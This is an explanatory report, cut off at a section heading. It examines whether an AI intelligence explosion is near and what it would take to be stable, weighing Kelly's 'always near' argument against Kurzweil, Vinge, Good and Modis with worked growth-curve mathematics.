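# Is the Singularity Always Near? Recurring Thresholds and the Stability of an Intelligence Explosion

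## What is an intelligence explosion, and what threshold is in dispute?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which progress in artificial intelligence speeds up because AI systems do the work of improving AI. This happens through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better successor, which then helps build a better one still. The idea dates from the late 1950s. Since the 1980s it has been associated with a second term, the singularity, which different writers use for quite different events. As of 2026, people disagree about whether either has begun, and much of the disagreement comes from how they define the terms.

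### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, he argues, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

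Everything up to the conclusion follows more or less from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine, but the conclusion needs a further assumption. A machine that can design a better machine might make only a small improvement, or take a long time to make it. Suppose that each generation is a tenth better than the last and takes twice as long to design. Improvement then continues forever but keeps slowing down. An explosion requires that the designers' ability grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and the definition cannot guarantee that. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this the centre of the subject. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and proposes that each side write down its return curve, so that historical observations can count against it.

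Good had made a guess about those returns a few years before. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had required only a machine "good enough" to design a better one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, then described the steps. If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and a "further small percentage increase in cost" would bring them to the baby Newton and beyond. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The argument depends on that percentage being small, which puts genius only a short way above ordinary ability. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that none exists, and in a note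 he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would run into insuperable problems of organisation.

In another note in the 1962 essay, he defines an "explosive" development as one far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. This definition concerns the rate of development and does not involve infinity.

The version of the argument current in 2026 requires a less capable machine than Good's, which had to be cleverer than its makers. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other AI researchers, starts from systems that can take over the work of today's AI researchers. Only some thousands of people do that work at the frontier. Because a company can copy an AI system and run the copies in parallel, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, and each better successor would enlarge this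 workforce again. Much of the acceleration would come from the number and speed of these systems. The possible result is years of AI progress in months or less, which is again a claim about a rate. The paper calls the outcome uncertain and, as InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports, names limits on computing hardware, work that resists automation and diminishing returns to research as things that could halt or prevent the explosion.

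### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to this line of thought. Vinge says in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* that he first used it in print in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. Most later writers go back to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In it, he expects technology to create entities with greater than human intelligence, and calls this event "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules."

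Vinge's event is broader than Good's. He lists four ways to reach it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Only some of these involve AI that improves AI. Vinge also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended.

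The word "singularity" predates Vinge, who quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann. Von Neumann said that accelerating technical progress "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge remarks that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considers superhuman intelligence essential. So by 1993 the term could already mean either a general acceleration of history or the invention of superhuman intelligence.

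Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. In the early 2000s, hardware performance curves would begin to level off because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work needed to sustain them. People would own some very powerful machines and would probably see the time as a golden age, but nothing would "wake up" and progress would end. In this scenario, the loop fails because design gets harder faster than the designers' tools improve. Good passes over this possibility in his conclusion.

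### An infinite value, a self-sustaining loop and a horizon

A threshold is a level past which a process behaves differently. The literature on the singularity describes at least three such levels, and much of the confusion comes from switching between them.

One meaning of "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Certain growth formulas reach such a point at a definite date. Since no number of people, computers or discoveries can really be infinite, the formula must stop describing the world by that date at the latest.

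Another threshold is the point where a feedback loop sustains itself. A nuclear chain reaction keeps going if each splitting nucleus causes, on average, at least one more to split, but below that level it dies out, however large the initial burst. For AI research, the comparable condition depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next. In the 2026 paper, according to the journalist Dong Jing (董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*), the loop starts to accelerate under full automation when the returns to research exceed one, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software.

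Another threshold is the horizon, a time past which nobody can predict. Vinge's remark about discarded models concerns this kind of threshold. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the idea on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Hal Finney opened the discussion by considering whether humans could understand posthumans at all. Such a horizon depends on who is predicting and what they want to know. Someone might be unable to foresee the politics of 2040 but still forecast that year's electricity demand fairly well.

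A nuclear reactor shows that these can come apart. As the operators draw out the control rods they reach a point where the chain reaction sustains itself, and this threshold is perfectly real. Just above it the number of neutrons doubles at a constant interval, so it is never infinite on any date. Nor is there a horizon, because engineers can calculate the reaction's course in advance, and they can push the rods back in. (Weather is nearly the reverse case: detailed forecasts fail after a couple of weeks, although nothing in the atmosphere has run away.)

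Good's argument would therefore not be refuted by a proof that AI progress can never become infinite, or by a demonstration that careful forecasters can predict some way past the arrival of superhuman machines. Conversely, good evidence that AI research has begun to sustain its own acceleration would not show that the future has become unpredictable.

Public argument in 2026 seldom keeps these apart. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* collects claims that were circulating that August. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, held that the singularity had arrived, as Elon Musk had a few weeks earlier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in May that humanity was in its "foothills". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that none of them had defined the word, which seems fair. His own case for the opposite view rests largely on people's ability to shut the systems down.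 But people can also shut down a reactor whose reaction sustains itself, so this ability doesn't show whether the AI feedback loop is self-sustaining. In the same article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, which a falling traveller may cross while "everything still seems the same as before". The comparison is less apt for a feedback loop, because researchers can at least try to measure the loop's strength while they are inside it.

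The threshold that matters for the intelligence explosion is therefore the self-sustaining loop. The infinite value and the horizon are also part of the dispute because critics often target them and some defenders have invited that criticism.

Three shapes of growth recur in this report. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time and never reaches infinity. Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that shrinks so quickly that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off.

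Only the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in a finite time, but a feedback loop can produce any of the three curves, depending on whether its returns hold steady, rise or run into a limit. Vinge's essay describes both an "exponential runaway" and progress on a "still-shorter time scale", which are, strictly, different curves.

### What it would mean for the growth to hold its course

A self-sustaining process can still be easy to stop. A forest fire sustains itself, but rain can put it out. So a separate question about any intelligence explosion is what would happen to it after a shock, such as a war, a chip shortage or a government order to halt.

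Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, so that it stands at 1,024 after ten years. Suppose that a shock stops all growth during the fourth year, with the quantity at 8. It might afterwards grow faster than before until it has caught up, and reach 1,024 on the original schedule. This is a return to the old trend. Or it might go back to doubling every year with the lost year never made up, and stand at 512. This is a lasting delay at the same rate, and the quantity will be half of what it would have been for as long as the growth continues. Or the shock might alter the rate itself. If the doubling time is two years from then on, the quantity reaches only 64. (A shock could also raise the rate, as when a war pours money into a technology.)

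From here on, a stable path is a course of growth that comes back to its earlier trend, as in the return case. A disruption is any shock or limit that delays the path for good, changes its rate or ends it. The definition of stability is deliberately strict because growth resumes in all of the cases above, so showing that it resumed does not show that the path was stable. The cases are also hard to tell apart early on. One year after the pause, the delayed quantity is 16 and the slowed one is about 11, a gap that noisy data could easily hide.

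How much a lasting delay matters depends on the question. A one-year delay makes almost no difference over a century of economic history, but it could be most of what a government can gain if it needs a year to set up oversight of AI research.

### Two questions

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2006 essay that the threshold only ever seems near, because accelerating growth looks from every point along it as if it were about to take off. Some past predictions fit his argument. Good guessed in 1962 that his explosive development would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not before the end of the century. Vinge conceded in 1993 that, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. But Vinge also predicted that talk of the singularity would become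 commonplace as the event approached, and that the event might still come as a great surprise. If he was right about that, there would be widespread alarm before a real explosion as well as before another false one, so we couldn't tell from the alarm alone which to expect.

The other question is whether such growth would remain stable once it became self-sustaining. Kelly's essay is also relevant here, because he argued that systems that build up order keep doing so without any special moment. The two questions need separate arguments. A threshold could be close but the growth beyond it fragile, so that an explosion begins and soon stalls for lack of chips or electricity. It is also possible that the general growth of technology is very robust while the threshold is still far off.

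Both questions are current in late 2026 because AI companies now publish figures on how much AI contributes to its own development. Anthropic says its systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the independent evaluator METR estimated in November that the company's models have been improving at 1.9 times their former rate. Hinton wrote in an October post, reported by 董, that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old but many researchers at the frontier have only recently come to believe it could happen soon.

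## Why did Kevin Kelly argue that the singularity is always near?

Kevin Kelly wrote *The Singularity Is Always Near* in 2006 for his blog, The Technium. The title is a retort to *The Singularity Is Near*, a book the inventor Ray Kurzweil had recently published. As Kelly tells it, Kurzweil compared the processing power of neurons with that of transistors and calculated that computers would overtake brains in about 2040. Kurzweil and others also hoped that anyone who lived that long would never have to die. Kelly compared this hope to the Rapture, when some Christians expect believers to pass bodily into heaven. Still, he agreed that technology was accelerating and expected a real change in human affairs, but he thought "singularity" was a misleading name for it.

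### The argument in steps

The essay is informal, and one of its objections, that superhuman AI might not make anyone immortal, is irrelevant to an intelligence explosion. The rest of its argument is roughly as follows.

1. An endless rise in machine intelligence requires people to build a mind smarter than their own that can in turn build a smarter one.
2. High intelligence does not guarantee this ability. A chimpanzee is hundreds of times smarter than an ant, by Kelly's reckoning, and still cannot make a mind smarter than a chimpanzee's.
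3. People assume that human minds have the ability, but nobody has shown it.
4. So the endless rise might never start (from 1 to 3).
5. Progress has been exponential for as far back as anyone can chart it, through technology and biological evolution to the beginning of the cosmos.
6. An exponential curve has the same character everywhere, so wherever a chart stops, the curve seems to shoot upwards at that point.
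7. So a person who drew the chart at any date in history would have put the singularity at that date (from 5 and 6).
8. A take-off that appears at every date comes from the way people draw charts and marks no real event (from 7).
9. Only someone who has reached a new level of organisation can perceive it.
10. People in the middle of a transition have not reached the new level yet.
11. So life will seem ordinary to them throughout, and they will recognise the change only in retrospect (from 9 and 10).
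12. So the singularity is no discrete event. It is a "traveling mirage" that moves along with life and technology as they evolve (from 8 and 11).

The essay's title comes from its argument about charts. Kelly's main example is Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity", which plots how quickly major events have followed one another over the history of life and technology. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the present. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended it, the singularity seemed to be arriving at that moment. Kelly then imagines Benjamin Franklin (who actually died in 1790) with the same chart in 1800, and concludes that Franklin would also have thought the singularity was imminent. Kelly later added drawings by Philip Winston that make the same point with an ordinary graph. A curve looks vertical thirty years out, but extending the graph by ten years makes that part look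 flatter, and a new vertical stretch appears at the new edge.

In the last step of his argument, Kelly introduces the word "extropic" for systems, such as life and technology, that build up order. He calls the singularity "a continuum woven into the very warp of extropic systems", and predicts that a chart drawn in 3006 will still show one approaching. In support, he suggests widening the meaning of intelligence to include evolution, which is a kind of learning. On that definition, intelligence has been making itself smarter since life began, and he sees no break in the process. Whether order builds up this reliably is a question of evidence, but even if it does, a process can continue without a break and still change its speed or mechanism. Natural selection produced cleverer animals over hundreds of millions of years without a designer. Recursive self-improvement would have designers at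 every step, so the long record of natural selection is weak evidence of how fast it would go.

### Could human minds start the loop?

Kelly explains his doubt about bootstrapping by distinguishing three types of mind. A Type 1 mind can imagine another kind of intelligence but cannot reproduce its own. A Type 2 mind can make artificial minds, but none substantially smarter than itself. A Type 3 mind can create one smart enough to make a still smarter generation. People assume they are Type 3, but Kelly thinks they might be Type 1, or that greater intelligence might have to evolve slowly.

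This part of the essay bears most directly on the self-sustaining loop. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers also describes each generation of intelligent systems creating a more intelligent one, a process that cannot start if humans cannot make the first such generation.

In his reply to Kelly that May, *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) attributed the chimpanzees' failure to their lack of the prerequisites for technology. A few small genetic changes, which he put at tens of thousands of bytes, gave humans a larger skull, a larger cortex and a workable thumb. People can therefore build instruments, look inside the brain and simulate what they find. He expected them to reverse-engineer the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years, and then to apply the principles on computers far more powerful than simulating a brain requires.

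Reverse-engineering a brain would show only that people are Type 2. The step to Type 3 depends on hardware, because a mind of human design running on a far more powerful machine would presumably outthink its makers. That seems plausible, but Kurzweil offers little argument for it. The twenty years ended in 2026, and nobody has reverse-engineered the brain to anything like that degree. Kurzweil had allowed that intelligent algorithms could also come from other sources, as those in the AI systems of 2026 mostly did.

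Kelly's classification also leaves out numbers. In the version of the explosion argument current in 2026, a company runs millions of copies of a system about as able as its human researchers. People who could build only their own equals could start this process, so at first it would not matter much whether they were Type 2 or Type 3. After that, the outcome depends on the return on the workforce's effort, which a yes-or-no classification cannot express.

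### Horizons, charts and levels

Kurzweil says that "singularity" is a metaphor referring to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that outside observers cannot easily see past. Densities at the horizon are large but finite, so in his view "discussions of infinity are not relevant".

In physics, a singularity is distinct from a horizon. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* describes a gravitational singularity as the point where the equations stop making sense, as when dividing by zero. The horizon is some distance away, where light can no longer escape. Kelly's essay conflates the two. It introduces the singularity as a boundary that no information can recross, then attacks the idea of an infinite slope. A commenter in Hacker News' discussion *The Singularity Is Always Near* pointed this out in 2026, and added that Vinge's 1993 essay never mentions black holes.

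Kurzweil's correction means that Kelly can no longer object to an infinite slope, but it also turns the singularity into a limit on foresight. Even this limit is a soft one, because Kurzweil says that seeing past the horizon is difficult but that people can use their intelligence to infer what lies beyond it. No graph could refute his remaining claim, that a profound change is coming and will be hard to forecast in detail.

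Kurzweil calls Drum's extension of the chart "utterly invalid". The chart measures time in years before the present and gives equal width to each tenfold step, so the stretch from 10,000 years ago to 1,000 years ago is as wide as the stretch from 1,000 to 100. The present, at zero years ago, lies infinitely far along such an axis, so extending the line always leads toward "now", whatever the data. Kelly had made the same complaint, and Kurzweil agrees that the extension fails "for just the reasons you cite", but they disagree about who made the mistake. Kurzweil says he used the chart only to show that the pace had quickened. He would extend a straight line only on a chart with a linear time axis and a logarithmic axis for the quantity, and then only while some technology is available to continue the trend.

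He got his date another way, by estimating that simulating every region of a human brain would take between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second and asking when affordable computers would reach that speed. Franklin's chart doesn't count against a forecast of this kind, because the level is fixed. Suppose that computers need thirteen more doublings to reach it and double once a year. A year later they need only twelve, so the level does not recede as they approach it, as a mirage would. The forecast may still be wrong, for instance because computing power is a poor guide to intelligence.

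Kurzweil's best example is the internet. Its predecessor, the Arpanet, went from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, then to 40,000 and 80,000, and only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, the same three doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million and changed how people in general lived. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic plot, but the network gained 70,000 nodes in the first and 70 million in the second. The effects differed because of the network's size relative to the world, since 80 million nodes, unlike 80,000, are enough to reach into most people's lives.

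That is a good answer to Kelly's inference that no real event happens anywhere on the curve because it looks the same everywhere. A smooth exponential has no special point of its own, but it crosses particular levels on particular dates, and some of those levels matter. (Kelly's inference also assumes exponential growth, and another Hacker News commenter objects that long-run economic growth has been faster than exponential.) But the Arpanet figures don't show which level would matter for AI. They also aren't an example of an explosion, because the network transformed daily life while doubling at the same steady rate as before.

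Kelly and Kurzweil also agreed more than their titles suggest. Kurzweil ends by agreeing that "the singularity is not a discrete event". In *Reinventing humanity*, he describes it as a "period of tremendous change" that begins with overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics during the first half of this century. Later summaries make the change he predicts sound more abrupt. Fortune (2026), for example, attributes to him the idea of an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. That is closer to the view Kelly attacked than to the one Kurzweil defended in 2006.

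### The objection from phase transitions

Kelly republished the essay in his Substack newsletter in early 2026. Kelly (2026) mentions in *Over the long term, the future is decided by optimists* that he sometimes reposts old blog pieces there. The copy on the blog has a new preface, in which he calls the technological singularity an "ongoing illusion" that will always appear to be about to happen, even if the real shift is already behind us.

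One commenter on Kelly's Substack post wrote that the essay eased the existential worries then going around. Another agreed that the argument works for smooth exponentials, because it shows that no point on the curve is special as a rate. But he objected that a phase transition, which is a change in how a system is organised, can be abrupt even when its cause changes smoothly. He called this symmetry breaking. A cooling bar of iron is the textbook case. Above about 770 degrees Celsius its atomic magnets point in different directions, and below that temperature they begin to line up. The iron can cool at a steady rate, so a graph of its temperature wouldn't show where the change will come. The reader thought the dispute over the singularity had always been about whether new forms of coordination emerge and reorganise everything beneath them. He saw signs that this time is different, though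 he allowed that it was too early to be certain.

Kelly appears to have written a reply to the critic, since it apologises for a conflation in his essay and anyone else would be unlikely to do that. The writer addresses the critic by name and admits conflating the phase transition with the intelligence explosion that was supposed to cause it. He then agrees wholeheartedly that "we could have a phase transition any day now", long before any singularity.

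If the reply is Kelly's, it changes his position less than it might seem to. In the 2006 essay, he already called the coming shift to another level real and expected it to gather over the next hundred years. The timing is new. If the shift could happen any day, it is not a mirage, so "always near" now applies only to the infinite slope that Kurzweil had disowned twenty years earlier. The reply gives no evidence that a transition is close, and no one could check "any day now" as a forecast. But Kelly apparently doesn't offer the essay as reassurance about the present, even if some readers took it that way.

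A phase transition and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Society might reorganise itself around large numbers of AI agents while AI progress keeps a constant doubling time. Or AI research might speed itself up for a year inside a few companies and leave most institutions as they were.

### Can people notice a transition from inside it?

Kelly called his claim about visibility the most important of his objections, but Kurzweil did not address it in his reply. To support the claim, Kelly argues that from a neuron's point of view, the growth from a few neurons to an alert mind would be a slow gathering of neurons, without disruption. He also says language emerged so gradually that it is comic to imagine someone at a campfire 100,000 years ago announcing that everybody is talking. In the repost he adds that this scene "could never happen". Esther Dyson, who was sympathetic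 to his argument, offered him the comparison of a dreamer who does not know that she could wake up.

None of these comparisons is very convincing. A neuron does not notice the mind because it cannot notice anything, but people keep records and take measurements, so they can detect changes that nobody feels, such as a one-degree rise in the planet's average temperature. Language probably emerged over so many generations that no speaker could remember a time before it. An intelligence explosion would happen within a few years, so nearly everyone who lived through it would remember the world before it. Some sleepers also realise that they are dreaming.

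The black-hole comparison that Bostrom made in 2026 supports Kelly less than it first seems to. A traveller who falls past the event horizon feels nothing unusual, although, as The Week quotes him, she is "henceforth forever separated from the rest of the universe". But if she has measured the mass of a quiet black hole beforehand, she can calculate where its horizon lies and know that she has crossed it. In the same interview, Bostrom similarly judges the state of a transition that he may already be inside. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but says that AI systems still lack the ability to keep learning from experience. Working with one, he says, is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is always the first day at the job.

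His comparison better illustrates a different danger. Crossing a horizon is irreversible, and people can lose the power to turn back well before anything around them looks wrong. This could happen even if they measured AI progress accurately, because those measurements would not show which options they had just lost.

Kelly's own first sentence also counts against him. The original text on The Technium begins with a "visceral sense" that people are living through a singularity-like event with computers and the web, though the repost softens this to "we seem to be". So in 2006 people, including Kelly, had noticed the transition to a networked world while it was under way. The industrial revolution is a clearer case because it is over. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, quoted in The New Atlantis, argues that it was the singularity, with unpredictable technology and the end of old limits on space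 and time, and that it had finished by the end of 1918. Contemporaries saw much of this. In 1829, before most of the railways were built, Thomas Carlyle proposed calling his own time the Mechanical Age.

Kelly's defence is that things will speed up, but the speed will mask the "real change", which is in the rules by which everything runs. On this view, people in 2006 noticed how fast the web was moving but not what it meant, and Carlyle saw machines without foreseeing what industrial society would be like. There is some truth in that, since people inside a transition often misjudge where it is going. But if whatever they notice is by definition not the real change, no observation could show Kelly to be wrong. The defensible claim is the weaker one that people can often tell that a large change is under way but are much worse at saying what it will lead to.

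Hindsight is also less decisive than Kelly supposes. A century after the supposed singularity, Shalizi and the writer who quotes him still disagree about whether it happened. The writer argues that a singularity whose occurrence is open to debate cannot be the one its believers hope for. The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson sides with Shalizi, saying "We missed it." He seems to mean that he was born too late, because his mother's generation grew up in a world lit by fire and died in one connected by electronics. People who remembered both worlds could recognise the change without the hindsight of a later level of organisation.

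More recently, Sam Altman has also described a singularity that feels ordinary from inside. He wrote in 2025 that humanity was already "past the event horizon" and that, as TechRadar quotes him, "the singularity happens bit by bit". By July 2026 he was saying it had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Fortune points out that on his account the transformation begins while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal, so each new AI capability can count as another sign of it. Kelly took the ordinary feel of life as a reason to think that no singular event was coming, whereas Altman treats it as compatible with an event that has already begun. Since both expect life to feel ordinary, we can't tell from how it feels which of them is right.

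## Does a growth curve always look as if it is about to take off?

Kelly's argument about charts holds for exponential growth and fails for hyperbolic growth. School algebra is enough to show both.

### An exponential has no knee

Suppose a quantity starts at A and doubles every d years, so that after t years it is x(t) = A · 2^(t/d). After another s years it is x(t + s) = 2^(s/d) · x(t). The factor 2^(s/d) does not depend on t, so waiting s years multiplies the whole curve by a constant without changing its shape. An observer who then rescales the vertical axis to fit the page gets the same picture as someone plotting it s years earlier.

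A quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. We draw it on two charts, each 10 centimetres high, one ending in year 10 and the other in year 20.

| Year | Value | Height on the chart ending in year 10 | Height on the chart ending in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.16 cm | under 0.001 cm |
| 7 | 128 | 1.25 cm | 0.001 cm |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 cm | 0.01 cm |
| 14 | 16,384 | – | 0.16 cm |
| 17 | 131,072 | – | 1.25 cm |
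| 20 | 1,048,576 | – | 10 cm |

On the shorter chart, the line starts to rise visibly around year 7 and is climbing steeply by year 10. On the longer one, the line is only a tenth of a millimetre above the axis at year 10 and doesn't rise visibly until around year 17. Wherever the chart ends, the line reaches a tenth of its final height about 3.3 doublings before the end.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, calls this bend the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. He thought information technology was just beginning to reach it. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis replies that exponentials have no knees. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, points out that the bend moves into the future as one extends the vertical scale and disappears on a logarithmic scale.

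We can date when a growth curve reaches a particular level, as in Kurzweil's internet example. In his parable, lily pads double every few days and the fish die once the pads cover the lake, on a date that depends on the lake's size.

### A hyperbola has an end

The simplest hyperbolic curve is x(t) = C / (T − t), where T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. If L is the time left, T − t, then x doubles when the denominator halves, which takes L/2 years. The time left is therefore always twice as long as the next doubling takes. The doublings still to come take L/2 + L/4 + L/8 + …, which adds up to L.

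Let T be year 100 and let the quantity start at 1. It reaches 2 in year 50, 4 in year 75 and 8 in the middle of year 87. An observer in year 0 has 100 years left and a doubling time of 50 years. An observer in year 75 has 25 years left and a doubling time of 12.5 years. Both are two of their own doubling times from the end, and if they rescale both axes, their charts look the same. But both put the end in year 100, so the predicted date does not recede as time passes.

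Kelly's argument fails for hyperbolic growth. If his Benjamin Franklin had accurately charted a hyperbolic process in 1800, he would have extrapolated to the same year as his successors in 1900 and 2000. The singularity would always have been near in relative terms, but that would have been no reason to expect its date to recede. The formula for world population that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in 1960, which reaches infinity in November 2026, is very nearly of this kind. The extrapolated date, T, is only the latest date at which growth can leave the hyperbola.

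The curve a process follows depends on how its growth changes with its size. Epidemiologists sometimes use the law dx/dt = r · x^p with p between 0 and 1, as in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026). Growth is exponential at p = 1 and slower below that. If p is greater than 1, x reaches infinity at a finite date, and p = 2 gives the hyperbola above. At p = 1.01, each doubling takes only 0.7 percent less time than the one before, so a dozen doublings would look exponential in any ordinary data. But if the first doubling takes a year, x still reaches infinity after about 145 years.

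Shrinking doubling times alone don't make a curve reach infinity in a finite time, though. Suppose that successive doublings take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on. A thousand doublings take about seven and a half years and a million take about fourteen. The total time keeps growing without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity. This is roughly what Kurzweil calls double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. In an email that Drum published in 2005, Kurzweil acknowledged that neither this curve nor an ordinary exponential reaches a mathematical singularity, though both reach "fantastic levels eventually".

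The computer scientist Ed Felten went further in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a blog post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity in machine intelligence, and that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment that world population once grew by 0.001 percent a year, then by 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. On the hyperbola above, the growth rate is 1/L, so those rates would correspond to 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years left.

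Christiano accepts that output has grown only about exponentially since 1950 and that no growth rate can rise forever, but he asks whether there is still room for growth to reach 10 or 100 percent a year. Most people would call that a singularity, whatever growth did afterwards. This seems to be the right question, and we cannot answer it from the shape of a chart.

### What the countdown chart measures

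Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart plots each milestone's age against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic axes. The two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells are at the top left, and the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web are at the bottom right. The points in between lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil also plots the same data on a linear time axis, where nearly everything seems to have happened very recently.

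The trend is a straight line on two logarithmic axes, which makes it a power law. Kelly and Kurzweil both discuss it as exponential growth, but an exponential speed-up would give a bent line on these axes. The slope here is close to 1, so the gap before the next milestone is roughly a fixed fraction of the milestone's age. The rate at which milestones arrive is one divided by the gap, and is therefore proportional to 1/age. Since age is the present date minus the milestone's date, the rate follows the hyperbola C / (T − t) again, with T set to the present.

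The person who drew the chart set that T by counting years back from his own time, not by estimating it from the data, so the extended line had to lead to "now". Drum extended the line to the month before his post and read off major inventions "about a week apart". If he had extended it to the last hour, he would have found them minutes apart.

Moving the origin from 2000 to 2200 increases the distance to a 10,000-year-old milestone by only 2 percent, to 10,200 years, but increases the distance to a 300-year-old milestone by two thirds, to 500 years. On a logarithmic axis, the old points barely move, so they line up about equally well with either origin, and only the latest milestones can be used to locate the end of the line.

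Modis compiled the fullest version of the data, which Kurzweil reproduces. He collected 302 milestones from fifteen timelines and merged them into 28 "canonical" ones, running from the Big Bang to the internet and counting back from the year 2000. His dates make it possible to try out other origins. Through the whole list, each gap is between 35 and 90 percent of the time then left until 2000, and typically about half. The last four gaps look like this:

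| From one milestone to the next | Gap in years | Share of the time left to 2000 | Share of the time left to 2050 | Share of the time left to 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance to industrial revolution | 316 | 59% | 54% | 43% |
| Industrial revolution to modern physics, electricity and cars | 123 | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| Modern physics, electricity and cars to DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy | 50 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
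| DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy to the internet and the human genome | 45 | 90% | 45% | 18% |

An end in 2050 fits about as well as one in 2000. An end in 2200 also fits the more than fifteen billion years up to the industrial revolution, and only the last three gaps between milestones are too short for it. Those three gaps depend on somebody's judgement that electricity, the transistor and the internet are separate milestones, each as important as the industrial revolution. A historian in the year 3000 might treat the first two as parts of the industrial revolution. The last gap would then run from 1777 to 1995, which is 52 percent of the time from 1777 to 2200, and the line would point to 2200 instead.

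Kurzweil anticipates the objection that the straight line depends on his choice of events, and replies that lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History, Carl Sagan and others all show it. But the people who compiled these lists lived at about the same time, so combining the lists cannot remove a bias towards recent events that they all share. Modis also counts only twelve of the fifteen lists as independent. One consisted of his own guesses, and one came without dates, so he supplied them. Another was an assignment that a biology professor had posted for his class. Only Sagan's list covered the entire range with dates.

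In an afterthought, Modis wonders whether the crowding of milestones is only a matter of perception. An acquaintance had told him to include Facebook, saying it was as important as the internet. If people gradually forget events, the milestones on a list drawn up in any century will crowd towards that century. Kelly's conclusion would then be right about this chart, because Franklin's list would have crowded towards 1800 for the same reason.

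History may still have accelerated despite this flaw. Some evidence, such as population figures, depends much less on what people find memorable. The flaw does not refute Kurzweil's date of 2045 either, because that date rests largely on hardware trends, as AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* also concludes.

### Modis's alternative

To turn the list into a forecast, Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all 28 are equally important. The change is then one divided by the gap. The forecast depends heavily on this definition, because "change" rises whenever the dates get closer together, and no separate measurement of change could contradict that rise.

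Modis then fitted two curves to the change per milestone. The first grows exponentially from each milestone to the next, so the gaps between milestones shrink by a constant factor and add up to a finite time, as they do on a hyperbola. It predicted further milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. The second curve was logistic, with the pace of change peaking in the mid-1990s and the next milestones in 2033, 2078 and 2146. The logistic curve fitted slightly better, though Modis calls that a weak argument. He also says the date of infinite change could easily be off by more than twenty years.

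The accelerating curve's prediction was wrong, because no such flood of milestones came in 2022. The logistic curve did not do much better if the language models of the early 2020s count as a milestone, since they came about a decade earlier than it predicted, but whoever compiles the list again has to decide whether they count.

### How early can an S-curve show itself?

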